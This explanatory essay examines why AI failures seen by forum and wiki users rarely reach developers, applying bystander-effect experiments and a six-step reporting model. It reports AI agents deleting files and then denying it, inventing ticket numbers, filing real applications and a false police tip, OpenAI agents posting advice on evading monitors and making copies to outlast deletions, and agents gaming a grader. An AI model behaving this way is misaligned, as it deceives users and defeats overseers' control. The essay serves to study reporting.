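# Why AI failures that people see go unreported in open communities, and what would get them reported

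## What it means for an observed AI failure to go unreported

Reporting an AI failure means telling someone who can act on it that an AI system has misbehaved. The report may go to the company that built the system, a security team, a regulator or a public database. Developers catch many failures in their own tests, but others appear only in use, and the people who see them are often programmers, hobbyists and volunteers who meet on forums, wikis and code-sharing sites. They tell one another what they saw, but they often seem to tell no one else. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected 698 separate incidents from five months of public posts on X in which an AI system appeared to act against its user's wishes or hide what it was doing. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public catalogues, held only a small fraction of them. Some of the people who posted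 may also have written to the company, but outsiders cannot check this.

One failure on one computer looks like bad luck. People can see that the same failure keeps happening, sometimes across products from different companies, only when reports from many users arrive in one place. Developers also need evidence to fix it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found in *FLARE-AI* (2026), a design for a shared reporting form, that developers need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it.

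### Failures, flaws, incidents and near misses

An AI failure is any behaviour of an AI system that its developer or operator did not intend, or that breaks the system's stated limits, whether or not it harms anyone. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and delete files with little supervision. If its user tells it to leave a folder alone and it rewrites the folder anyway, that is a failure, even if the new version is better. A flaw is a repeatable weakness that can produce failures. If the agent loses track of its instructions in every long session, that is a flaw, and the rewritten folder is one result. A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example by hiding a line of text in a web page to make the agent send its user's passwords to a stranger.

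An incident is an event in which an AI failure caused harm or crossed a boundary that a particular rule or database names. For example, an agent might delete a shop's only copy of its order book. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when the agent tries to delete the order book but the disk is write-protected.

Flaws, then, are lasting conditions, while incidents and near misses are events that happen at a particular time. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, make the same distinction, except that they count near misses as a kind of incident. They found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and later definitions still differ. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies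 NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits set by its operator. The definition does not require any effect on outsiders.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows the difference. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident in the agencies' sense. It is closer to a near miss on Wei and Heim's definition, since no harm followed, and the EU AI Act's "serious incident" category sets a different threshold. Someone on a forum doesn't need to decide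 which of these categories a failure fits before reporting it to the developer.

### Open communities and models without an operator

An open community is a group that anyone can join or read, such as a forum, a wiki, an open-source project or a model-sharing site, and whose members have no duty to an employer to report failures. Wei and Heim note that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for particular groups of aviation workers, including pilots, dispatchers and technicians. Joining a forum about chatbots does not give a member a similar channel. The forum's moderators may remove spam and abuse, but their role does not oblige them to pass on what members say about the software.

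Many members of these communities run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. When people use a hosted model, the company's servers handle every request, so its staff may find a failure in the logs even if the user never mentions it. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, where its developer can't see it, and often after a third party has modified it. There may be no operator other than the user. If that user doesn't report a failure, no one else has a record of it. This situation is not rare. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums for accounts of agents misbehaving. They found 4,367 posts with at least one, of which 654 came from two forums centred on running models locally.

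### Six steps from sight to report

Suppose Ines, a member of a programming forum, asks a coding agent to delete the old log files from a project. The agent deletes the logs and also a folder of interview notes. When she asks about the folder, it replies that it deleted only logs. There are similar real cases. In one listed by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, released the site, deleting files in the process, and later attributed the message to the user.

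The developer will hear of the deletion from Ines only if she notices something odd, recognises it as an AI failure, judges that it matters, feels responsible for reporting it, finds someone to report it to, and accepts the burden of reporting. This list adapts a model that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley devised for bystanders in emergencies. *Personal Traits of the People Who Help* gives their five stages as noticing the emergency, interpreting it as one, accepting responsibility, knowing how to help and deciding to act. *Empowering bystanders* (Borthakur, Crockett and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same model to bullying in universities. For AI failures, the second stage needs splitting, because a person can be quite sure that the software caused a problem and still think it trivial. Latané and Darley also had in mind sudden emergencies, which call for immediate action, whereas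 Ines can report the deletion next week and so might intend to report it but forget.

The failure may go unreported because she does not open that folder for months. The agent's answer makes this more likely. False accounts of what an agent had done made up about a tenth of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from their posts. They also showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it was to notice. The kinds rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). These ratings are opinions, and about half came from people who had never encountered the failure they were rating. But if they are roughly right, the failures people discuss on forums are, on the whole, less serious than the failures that occur.

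If she does find the folder gone, she might blame herself or the program that synchronises her disk, and the agent's denial makes that more likely. Or she might decide that the mistake was hers because her instruction was vague. Specialists have trouble here too, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that no sharp line separates an agent that is bad at following instructions from one that pursues a different goal. Ines doesn't need to decide which it was, since both are failures, but a person who thinks only the second kind is worth mentioning won't report it. Failures that originate before the user's session are harder still to recognise. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that users are more attuned to failures they experience directly than to those rooted in a system's design or in the way a company released it. Ines could notice a missing folder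 without ever learning that the maker knew of a weakness in long sessions and didn't disclose it.

Then Ines restores the notes from last week's backup, loses an hour, and dismisses the failure as minor. Experiencing a failure seems to make people take it less seriously. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. One participant threw away everything an agent had done, redid the fix by hand, and called the failure "slightly serious". Ines's judgment is reasonable for her own loss, but it is a poor guide to the value of a report, which depends on the next user, who may have no backup.

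If the loss seems serious to her, she may well post about it. Other members sympathize, three say it happened to them too, and somebody explains how to remove the agent's permission to delete. Each of them can assume that someone else has told the company. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. The advice also gives people less reason to report the failure, because it solves the problem for everyone in the thread. When Mittal and colleagues asked people what they would do after a failure, most of the longer-term answers were fixes of this kind, such as rewording the instructions (36 per cent of the measures proposed), tightening the agent's permissions and checking its work by hand. The survey covered repairs and changed habits, though, so it doesn't show how many people would also have reported the failure.

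Even if Ines feels that reporting the failure is up to her, she may not know where to report it. The agent comes from one company, the model inside it from another, and the add-on that gave it access to her disk from a volunteer with a pseudonym. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where a report should go, and that many did not know of the channels OpenAI and Anthropic already run. Some of the forms they compared take only security vulnerabilities, so they may not cover the deletion of her notes, which involved no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA now advise developers to open channels for reports from affected outsiders, but the advice is voluntary. She could even complain to the AI system itself and believe that she has reported the failure. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, xAI's chatbot Grok gave a user fictitious ticket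 numbers, waiting times and human review teams over several months for edits the user had submitted.

Finally, reporting takes effort and carries risk. A useful report needs the version, the settings and the session log, and Ines's log contains her employer's code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list confidentiality as one reason professional developers may not share such transcripts. According to Borthakur and colleagues, the most reported barrier for witnesses of workplace bullying is fear of retaliation or harm to their careers. A forum member who writes under a pseudonym has less reason to fear these, and is probably deterred more by the evening of unpaid work that a report takes.

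Because a report needs all six steps, small obstacles at each one can keep most observers silent. If four in five observers got past each step, only about one in four would report (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). These numbers are invented, and real people may skip steps. For example, someone who comes across a "report" button may press it without considering whether they have a duty to. Removing one of six equal obstacles would raise the share who report only to about a third. But if nearly everybody stops at one particular step, work on the other five achieves almost nothing.

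### Unseen, unreported, ignored or withheld

A public database may have no entry for a failure for several reasons. Perhaps nobody saw the failure. Perhaps Ines saw it and told no one able to act. Only then is it unreported in the strict sense, because the observer stayed silent. She may instead have sent a report that got an automatic reply and was never read, so the company ignored it. Or the company may have found the deletion in its own logs and withheld it. Better monitoring would help more with unseen failures, and more staff would help more with ignored ones, but it probably takes a law or an insider to reveal what a company withholds.

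It is hard to tell from data whether users missed a failure or saw it and didn't report it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked about 63,000 as failures of some kind, and in 79 per cent of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users accepted a confident wrong answer and so didn't see the failure. Others stopped typing, and a transcript cannot show whether they left satisfied or in disgust. Most of the conversations contained only one message from the user, which left no room for a complaint. Among the longer ones, the share of failures with no overt sign fell to half. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same questions, and most of the remaining failures were again of the invisible kind, though that test had no live users.

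A failure can also move from one condition to another. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and the police learned of it in early October. For about two months, Anthropic had not seen the failure. For a short time afterwards, Anthropic knew and the police did not. If that had continued, the failure would have counted as withheld.

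### A thousand views and no report

Ines's thread has a thousand views, but a report is a message to someone who can fix, investigate or record the failure, and nobody has sent one. Threads sometimes reach such a person by luck. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an incident with a coding agent from the company Replit that came to light on X and drew enough attention to force an update. A failure involving a folder of interview notes is unlikely to draw that much attention.

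A thousand views do not mean a thousand observers. Some views are repeat visits, and the other readers have only Ines's account, not the session log. Even so, it is odd for a long thread to produce no report. Suppose that each of a thousand readers had a one in 200 chance of reporting and decided independently. The probability that nobody reported would be 0.995 to the power of 1,000, which is under 1 per cent. If each reader's chance were one in 1,000, it would still be only about 37 per cent. If threads of that size regularly produce no report, then either each reader's chance is well below one in 1,000, for instance because hardly anyone can find anyone to report to, or the readers' decisions are not independent, and each holds back because the others are there.

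## How much goes unreported: the DSEWiki case and other measurements

Ines and her thousand readers are invented, and in one of the best-documented real cases, few people were around to notice. In May and June 2026, agents run by OpenAI filled DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers, with thousands of messages to one another. A moderator saw the messages and spent weeks deleting them. Outside researchers didn't work out what the messages were until late August, and the public heard about them on 4 September.

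### Six weeks of deleting

DSEWiki dates from 2001. Helmut Leitner runs it from Graz, Austria, on a server that hosts several small wikis, according to Cornelißen's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026). Few people still wrote there. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

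The agents had limited time to answer research questions, such as looking up wages in US statistics. They had permission to read the internet "but not to write on it", according to the researchers' report quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). They still posted answers on the wiki, which saved work for later groups of agents that got the same questions. Over time, they also began posting advice on evading restrictions and human monitors. OpenAI didn't intend any of this, so it counts as an AI failure.

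*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) takes the main dates from the researchers' report. The agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began dumping links on DSEWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed and started clearing up. Traffic rose sharply on 16 June, with some 13,000 edits over the next week. By 19 June the agents had detected that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and began making spare copies under names starting with ZZZ. They stopped on 22 June, apart from one more burst on 1 and 2 July.

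The moderator could not keep up with the agents. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, tens of hours in all. At the height of the traffic, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The clean-up continued for five weeks after the edits stopped. Published totals range from about 13,400 to 18,000 edits, mostly because they cover different things. Cornelißen explains that the researchers' figure of 18,000 covers six wikis together, Reuters' figure of more than 15,000 covers DSEWiki alone, and the data that anyone can check contain 13,403 edits on DSEWiki.

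The four researchers who identified the activity, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, were searching the open web for stray agents. They started after OpenAI disclosed in July that other OpenAI agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and a chatbot suggested old wikis as one place to look. According to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026), they recognised the agents by their speed and by user names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Their report, the Reuters story and a notice from Leitner all came out on the same day. DSEWiki, which anyone could edit for 25 years, now requires a password.

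OpenAI almost certainly knew much earlier. According to a chronology by the independent researcher Kenneth DeGraff, recounted in *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an OpenAI address first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day. The company then said nothing in public about the wiki for ten weeks. Its 31 August reply to questions from members of Congress about the Hugging Face break-in mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities" in a footnote but did not name the wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when it had learned of it. The European Commission has received an incident report from OpenAI but won't say when. So the moderator apparently did not report the failure, and OpenAI then withheld it from the public.

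### What the moderator thought it was

The moderator noticed nine days after the first links appeared, and OpenAI seems to have noticed by 21 June. Some press accounts leave the moderator out. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* wrongly reports that nobody noticed anything until late August, which is when outsiders worked out that the posts came from AI agents and prepared to say so publicly.

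Neither the researchers' timeline nor the press coverage seems to record what the moderator took the posts to be, or whether the moderator told anyone. The word "spam" in the timeline may be the researchers' own. The accounts don't name the moderator, but it may well have been Leitner, who owns the site and signs its notices. According to the notice of 4 September, DSEWiki had been the target of heavy activity by AI agents in the past months. Leitner knew this by that morning but could have learned it from the researchers or a reporter, so the notice doesn't show what anyone thought in June. The moderator may also have written to somebody in June and never received an answer, in which case the failure was reported but ignored.

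Still, spam is the most likely guess. Old wikis attract it constantly, and the usual response is to delete it. Even Reuters, which knew the whole story, described similar behaviour on other sites as in some respects "closer to spam" than to hacking. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. In June that was weak evidence, because anyone can register under any name, though it looks like an obvious clue now.

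The false tip to the Philadelphia police also went unreported. Anthropic's model submitted it to a site that collects information on unsolved murders, and Fortune reported in October that it was marked as spam. If a filter marked it, perhaps nobody at the police saw it. If a person did, they had no reason to think it came from a malfunctioning AI system. Either way, the police didn't know there was an AI failure to report. When Anthropic finally told them, they called the delay unacceptable.

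### One observer and six steps

Of the six steps between seeing a failure and reporting it, the moderator clearly took the first. The report most likely stopped at the second, recognising the posts as an AI failure. The moderator gave up so many evenings that they surely thought the problem mattered, at least to the wiki, and felt responsible for dealing with it. But a moderator can feel wholly responsible for a site without feeling any responsibility to tell OpenAI about its agents. If the moderator did suspect OpenAI, they would still have had to find somebody there to write to and gather evidence that the posts were OpenAI's, after spending the evening deleting them.

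Diffusion of responsibility explains little of this, because the wiki got two edits a year and hardly anyone else was there to act. The moderator might still have left the matter to OpenAI, assuming it already knew what its own agents were doing, but that assumption doesn't depend on how many people are watching. The visit on the 21st suggests it would have been wrong for at least part of June.

If OpenAI had received a report on 2 June and acted as quickly as it seems to have done on 21 and 22 June, the agents would have stopped before the week in which they made most of their edits, and the moderator would have avoided most of the deleting. But someone at the company would have had to read a stranger's message about a tiny wiki, and OpenAI might well have treated it as spam.

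An operator with paid staff did better, though at a later date. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool that it hosts and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that Wikimedia discovered this, not OpenAI. Wikimedia has engineers who study its traffic, whereas DSEWiki relied on someone working in their free time. But by October wiki operators had also had a month to read about DSEWiki, so Wikimedia's staff knew what such agents looked like. It is hard to say which advantage mattered more.

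### The search for other sites

Within hours of the report's publication, volunteers began to find more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord, traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could read the agents' posts, but for most sites they could not tell which company had run the agents.

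Other searchers got different totals. Andrew Yoon, of the group CivAI, counted 18 additional sites. DeGraff counted 21, and the original researchers' own list had grown to 30 by 10 September, including DSEWiki. Reuters reviewed findings from six researchers and groups and could not check each one, but all six reported more than ten sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, mentions nearly 30 edits that agents left on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki from May to July.

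Somebody runs each of these sites, yet according to Cornelißen nobody outside a small circle of researchers knew of the DSEWiki activity before Reuters published. The operators of the 30 sites didn't necessarily all see the activity and stay silent. One site is Vanderbilt University's link shortener, which turns long web addresses into short ones. A link from 2011 that had been getting about one visit every two days got 54,250 on 18 June 2026. The university's public statistics page recorded the jump, but quite possibly no one looked. On RubyGems, a library from which programmers install software, agents published about 80 nearly empty packages, which the staff may have taken for ordinary junk. The chemistry teacher may have seen the edits and not cared. We can't tell from a list of addresses which of these explanations applies to each site.

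The lists could at least help to estimate how many sites nobody has found. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching a second batch. If the second batch contains few marked fish, the lake must hold many more than anyone has caught. In the same way, if one searcher finds n₁ sites, another finds n₂, and m sites appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Suppose that 14 of Yoon's 18 sites were also among DeGraff's 21. The estimate would be 21 × 18 / 14, or 27 sites. With an overlap of only 9 it would be 42. (Both overlaps are invented.)

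The formula assumes that the two searches were independent, but the searchers started from the same published data and could read one another's finds. That makes their lists overlap more than they otherwise would, so the estimate is too low. It also doesn't count agents that left none of the known phrases. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### Records that do not depend on reports

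The unreported share is easier to measure where a fuller record exists, as it does in hospital patients' charts. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Reviewers had examined the records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and identified the cases in which medical care had done harm. The hospitals' own reporting systems had captured about 14 per cent of these events. The hospitals said staff hadn't regarded most of the others as something to report.

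Hospital staff are trained professionals whose employers tell them where to send reports and expect them to send some. If they report one harmful event in seven, forum members, who have none of these advantages, probably report a smaller share. I don't think the comparison supports much more than that.

A nurse may also keep quiet for fear of blame, but a forum member who only watched a chatbot go wrong has less reason to worry about that.

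OpenAI has a similar record of its own staff's agents. In 2026 the company said that its automated monitor had flagged everything its employees reported, along with other cases. If the monitor's flags are n₁ in the fish formula and the employees' reports are n₂, every report appears on both lists, so m equals n₂ and the estimated total is n₁, which would mean the monitor missed almost nothing. That estimate may be too low, because employees tend to report conspicuous failures, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch, and both may miss the same quiet ones. The extra flags also aren't all failures that someone saw and didn't report. Some are presumably false alarms, and others concern agents that nobody was watching at the time. To work out what share of observed failures the employees reported, outsiders would need to know how many of the flagged failures were real and how many of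 those a person had seen.

Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment that produced a nearly complete record of this kind, although the observers were AI agents. A hundred agents worked on mathematics problems, and one found a way to cheat the automatic marker. The cheat spread, but 62 per cent of the agents never learned of it. Fourteen per cent used it, and 24 per cent objected, some by filing bug reports. So about five in eight of the agents that knew of the cheat objected, though people may behave quite differently. The objections didn't stop the cheating, partly because nobody was monitoring the feedback channel at the time.

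### Planting failures to count the reports

No such record exists for open communities. The reporting rate is the share of observed failures that somebody reported, so calculating it requires counts of both. Developers hold most of the reports and rarely publish counts. Observed failures are also hard to count. A company's logs include failures that its users never noticed and omit those of downloaded models, while forum posts cover only what people chose to discuss. DSEWiki is known only because four people went looking, and nobody can say how typical it was.

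Researchers could measure the reporting rate by planting failures. Companies already do something similar when they send employees fake phishing emails and count how many report them. Suppose a forum's moderators agree to host a help bot, and members know that tests will happen sometime during the year. On chosen days the bot does something visibly wrong but harmless, such as claiming to have run code that it never ran. The server logs show how many people opened the thread, and the bot's developer counts the messages received about the failure. If members reported 28 of 200 planted failures, the reporting rate would be 14 per cent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The margin would be wider if one member had sent most of the reports.

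The same test could show whether people are less likely to report a failure when more people see it. Suppose that 60 per cent of planted failures go unreported when ten people see each one. If the ten decide independently, each has about a 5 per cent chance of reporting, since 0.95 to the power of 10 is about 0.6. If a hundred such people saw each failure, only about 0.6 per cent of failures should go unreported. If half still did, each person's chance of reporting would have dropped to about 0.7 per cent, probably because of the presence of the others. The researchers would have to decide at random how many members see each post, because otherwise the drop might occur only because busy threads attract more casual readers.

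Afterwards they could ask the people who stayed silent whether they missed the false claim, thought it trivial, or looked for an address to report it to and gave up. The answers would be more useful than the overall rate for choosing a remedy, although people don't always remember why they did nothing.

Planted failures have to be harmless, so people may report them less often than serious ones. They also have to be visible, while the survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests that serious failures are often hard to notice. A test would therefore measure reporting of minor, obvious failures. Something like the DSEWiki traffic, which grew over weeks and looked like spam, would be very hard to imitate. Once members know about the tests, some will watch the bot more closely than usual, and others may mistake a real failure for a test and ignore it. The researchers can make that mistake less likely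 by announcing each planted failure within a day or two, but this also reminds everyone that more are coming.

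## Diffusion of responsibility: what the bystander experiments show

Since the 1960s, psychologists have staged emergencies, much as researchers could plant failures on a forum, and counted how many people report them. They vary how many others seem to be watching. In most of these experiments, each person is less likely to act when others are there, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Diffusion of responsibility is one of its causes, and several can operate in the same forum thread.

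### Three readers of one thread

Suppose Tomas, Amira and Joon all read Ines's post about the deleted folder, and none of them writes to the company.

Tomas is sure that the agent malfunctioned and thinks the company ought to hear about it. But the page shows a thousand views, and he feels no more obliged to report it than anyone else, which is diffusion of responsibility. He may also assume that somebody has already reported it, a factual guess that could be right.

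Amira is alarmed that the agent denied what it had done. Then she reads the replies, which are mostly jokes and advice about permissions, and concludes that agents do this all the time. Some of the people joking had also been uneasy until they read the other jokes. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Joon would report the failure, but the company takes reports on a public page. He's afraid an engineer will embarrass him by answering in front of everyone that the instruction was badly worded and closing the matter.

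There are six steps from seeing a failure to reporting it. Amira stops at recognising the failure or judging that it matters, Tomas at feeling responsible, and Joon at accepting the burden. Tomas might report the failure himself if he learned that nobody else had. That news wouldn't prompt Amira to report, because she sees nothing to report, and Joon would be more likely to use a private form.

### A seizure over the intercom

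*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which people could not see how anyone else reacted. Darley and Latané started from a newspaper story that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and done nothing. Later research found that the story was badly wrong, and at least one neighbour had shouted at the attacker.

Each student in the experiment sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't ask the others what they were doing. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he stammered, choked and begged for help, and after 125 seconds his voice stopped. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell an assistant at the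 end of the corridor. This measured reporting, which the researchers distinguished from direct help such as breaking up a fight.

| Listeners, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported before the voice stopped | Average time to report | Chance that at least one of that many would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

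The last column is calculated from the third. If each of five listeners has a 31 per cent chance of reporting and they decide independently, all five stay silent with probability 0.69 to the power of 5, or about 16 per cent. If each had the same 85 per cent chance as a student who thought they were alone, all five would stay silent less than once in 10,000 trials. The bystander effect therefore almost exactly cancelled the benefit of having more listeners, since a lone listener stays silent 15 per cent of the time. The very close match is partly luck, because the 31 per cent is only four of 13 students. The victim also waited longer for help. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had acted, but none of those who thought four others were listening had done so.

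The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students had never decided against helping and were still hesitating when the experiment ended. Five students believed that the other listener was a premedical student with experience in an emergency ward, and all five reported the emergency, but five is too few to show whether people leave emergencies to someone better qualified.

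The students told the researchers afterwards that they had known others were listening but that it had made no difference to them, though the results suggest it had. Forum members may be similarly wrong about why they did not report a failure. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024) surveyed about 1,560 people in Spain, who imagined witnessing such violence either alone or with others present. They rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower when there were other witnesses (5.14 against 5.45), but their stated intention to call the police hardly changed. People's sense of duty can apparently weaken a little without changing what they say they would do, though it is easier to say in a questionnaire that you would call the police than to do it.

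### Smoke in the waiting room

The intercom ruled out pluralistic ignorance, because nobody could see whether the others looked worried. In another experiment, described in the essay *Bystander Apathy*, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent left to report the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups. Of the students who sat with two of the researchers' accomplices, who ignored the smoke, 10 per cent reported it.

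If the students in each group of three had behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have raised the alarm in 98 per cent of the groups. In fact, a group of three was only half as likely to raise it as one person alone. Those who didn't report tended to offer harmless explanations, such as a leak in the air conditioning. They seem to have stopped believing that there was an emergency, so they hardly considered whose job it was to report it.

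The two experiments have different implications for a forum. Adding observers barely changed the chance that someone would report the seizure, but it made a report much less likely in the smoke experiment, where people could see one another doing nothing.

### Why a victim can do better in a crowd

Later research has confirmed that an individual is less likely to help when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found an average effect of g = −0.35, meaning that helping was about a third of a standard deviation lower than when people were alone. If half of all people would help when alone, an effect of that size would lower that share to roughly 35 per cent.

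A victim needs at least one bystander to act, and a developer needs at least one observer to report a failure. Suppose N people observe a failure and each has a chance p of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody reports it is (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to e^(−Np), where Np is the average number of reports such a failure would produce, so silence becomes more likely only if p falls faster than N rises. Ten observers with a 10 per cent chance each all stay silent 35 per cent of the time. If the audience grows to a hundred and each person's chance drops to 2 per cent, the probability of silence falls to 13 per cent. The larger audience would do worse only if each person's chance dropped to about 1 per cent or lower. At 0.5 per cent, the probability of silence would be 61 per cent.

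*Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) found this pattern in the older experiments after correcting a small arithmetical error in a 1981 review. When bystanders sat apart but knew of one another, as in the seizure experiment, each was less likely to help as the group grew, but the victim got help from 89 per cent of groups, compared with 82 per cent of lone bystanders. The group figure is an estimate, because the other bystanders in those experiments did not exist and researchers had to calculate what a real group would have done. When bystanders could see or talk to one another, larger groups did not make help more likely.

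*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) analysed surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9 per cent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim. On average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.10, so ten more multiplied them by about 2.6.

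This is good evidence that people in crowds do help, but it doesn't refute the bystander effect, since the researchers could not observe how the same people would have behaved alone. They also counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as interventions, and their footage came mainly from nightlife and business districts. The footage had no sound, so the count leaves out spoken interventions and warnings that someone was calling the police.

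### Danger makes the problem obvious

Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect in dangerous situations, when a perpetrator was present, and when helpers risked physical harm. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those sitting alone went to help, but only 6 per cent of those sitting with another supposed participant did. When he was large and brutal, 44 per cent of those sitting alone and 40 per cent of those sitting with someone else went to help.

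SPSP, a professional society of psychologists, gives two reasons. Danger removes any doubt that someone needs help, and having other people around makes it feel safer to step in. However, the review *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites research using camera footage in which the danger of an incident did not predict whether bystanders intervened.

An AI failure on a forum has few of the features that weaken the bystander effect. Reporting takes Ines's readers time but puts them in no danger, and there is no attacker to restrain, so they don't need one another's protection. Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker effect when the other people were not strangers and when they were physically present and free to react. Forum members are often strangers who know one another only by user name. We should probably expect as strong a bystander effect on a forum as in any setting.

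### Requests by e-mail and chat

The online experiments test this more directly, though mostly with small favours. *Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005) summarises several. In Markey's 2000 study, a researcher's assistant entered 400 chat rooms, each with 2 to 19 other people, and asked how to look up a user's profile. Answers took longer when more people were present, but this pattern almost disappeared when the assistant addressed one person by name. Markey didn't assign room sizes at random, so busy rooms may have differed from quiet ones in other ways. The study also measured how long people took to help, whereas people who see an AI failure may never report it.

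Barron and Yechiam (2002) controlled who received which message, and may have assigned people at random. They sent e-mails asking whether a university had a biology faculty, addressing each one to either one person or five. According to the blog Hashout (2007), they contacted 240 people at the Technion in Israel. About 64 per cent of those addressed alone replied, compared with half of those addressed in a group, and the lone recipients were twice as likely to be "very helpful". Still, if five recipients each independently have a 50 per cent chance of replying, the sender gets at least one answer about 97 per cent of the time.

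Blair and colleagues tried larger groups. They sent 400 graduate students a message from a supposed fellow student who couldn't find the library's website. The message appeared to go to the recipient alone or to 1, 14 or 49 others as well, all with invented names. Of those who saw at most one other name, 36 per cent replied, compared with 14 per cent of those who saw 14 or 49. The researchers had expected replies to fall steadily with group size, but adding one other recipient made almost no difference, and neither did going from 14 to 49. The two longer lists may have had similar effects because many e-mail programs showed only the first 10 to 15 names, so the lists looked much alike.

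If the 14 per cent rate held in real groups, a message to 15 people would go unanswered about one time in ten, and a message to 50 about one time in 2,000. A message to one person goes unanswered around 64 per cent of the time. Stalder checked this experiment and two by Barron and Yechiam, and found in each that individuals replied less in larger groups but the sender was more likely to get help.

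Not every online study found a bystander effect. Lewis and colleagues (2004) asked students to complete a questionnaire and told them that 0, 1, 14 or 49 others had also received it, and response rates did not differ. Blair and colleagues relay a plausible explanation: most surveys need many answers, so even a student whose name appeared alone would probably assume that many others had been asked. Reports of AI failures are like survey answers in that additional ones can still be useful. A developer can learn from fifty reports of a deleted folder, but not from one, that the problem recurs and under which settings. But a reader who believes that one report is enough has a reason to leave it to somebody else, a situation game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma.

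Fatkin and Lansdown (2017), in *Group size and personalization's effect on Facebook message response rates*, found that greeting people personally drew more replies. They also questioned whether diffusion of responsibility applies online in its usual form.

### From favours to failure reports

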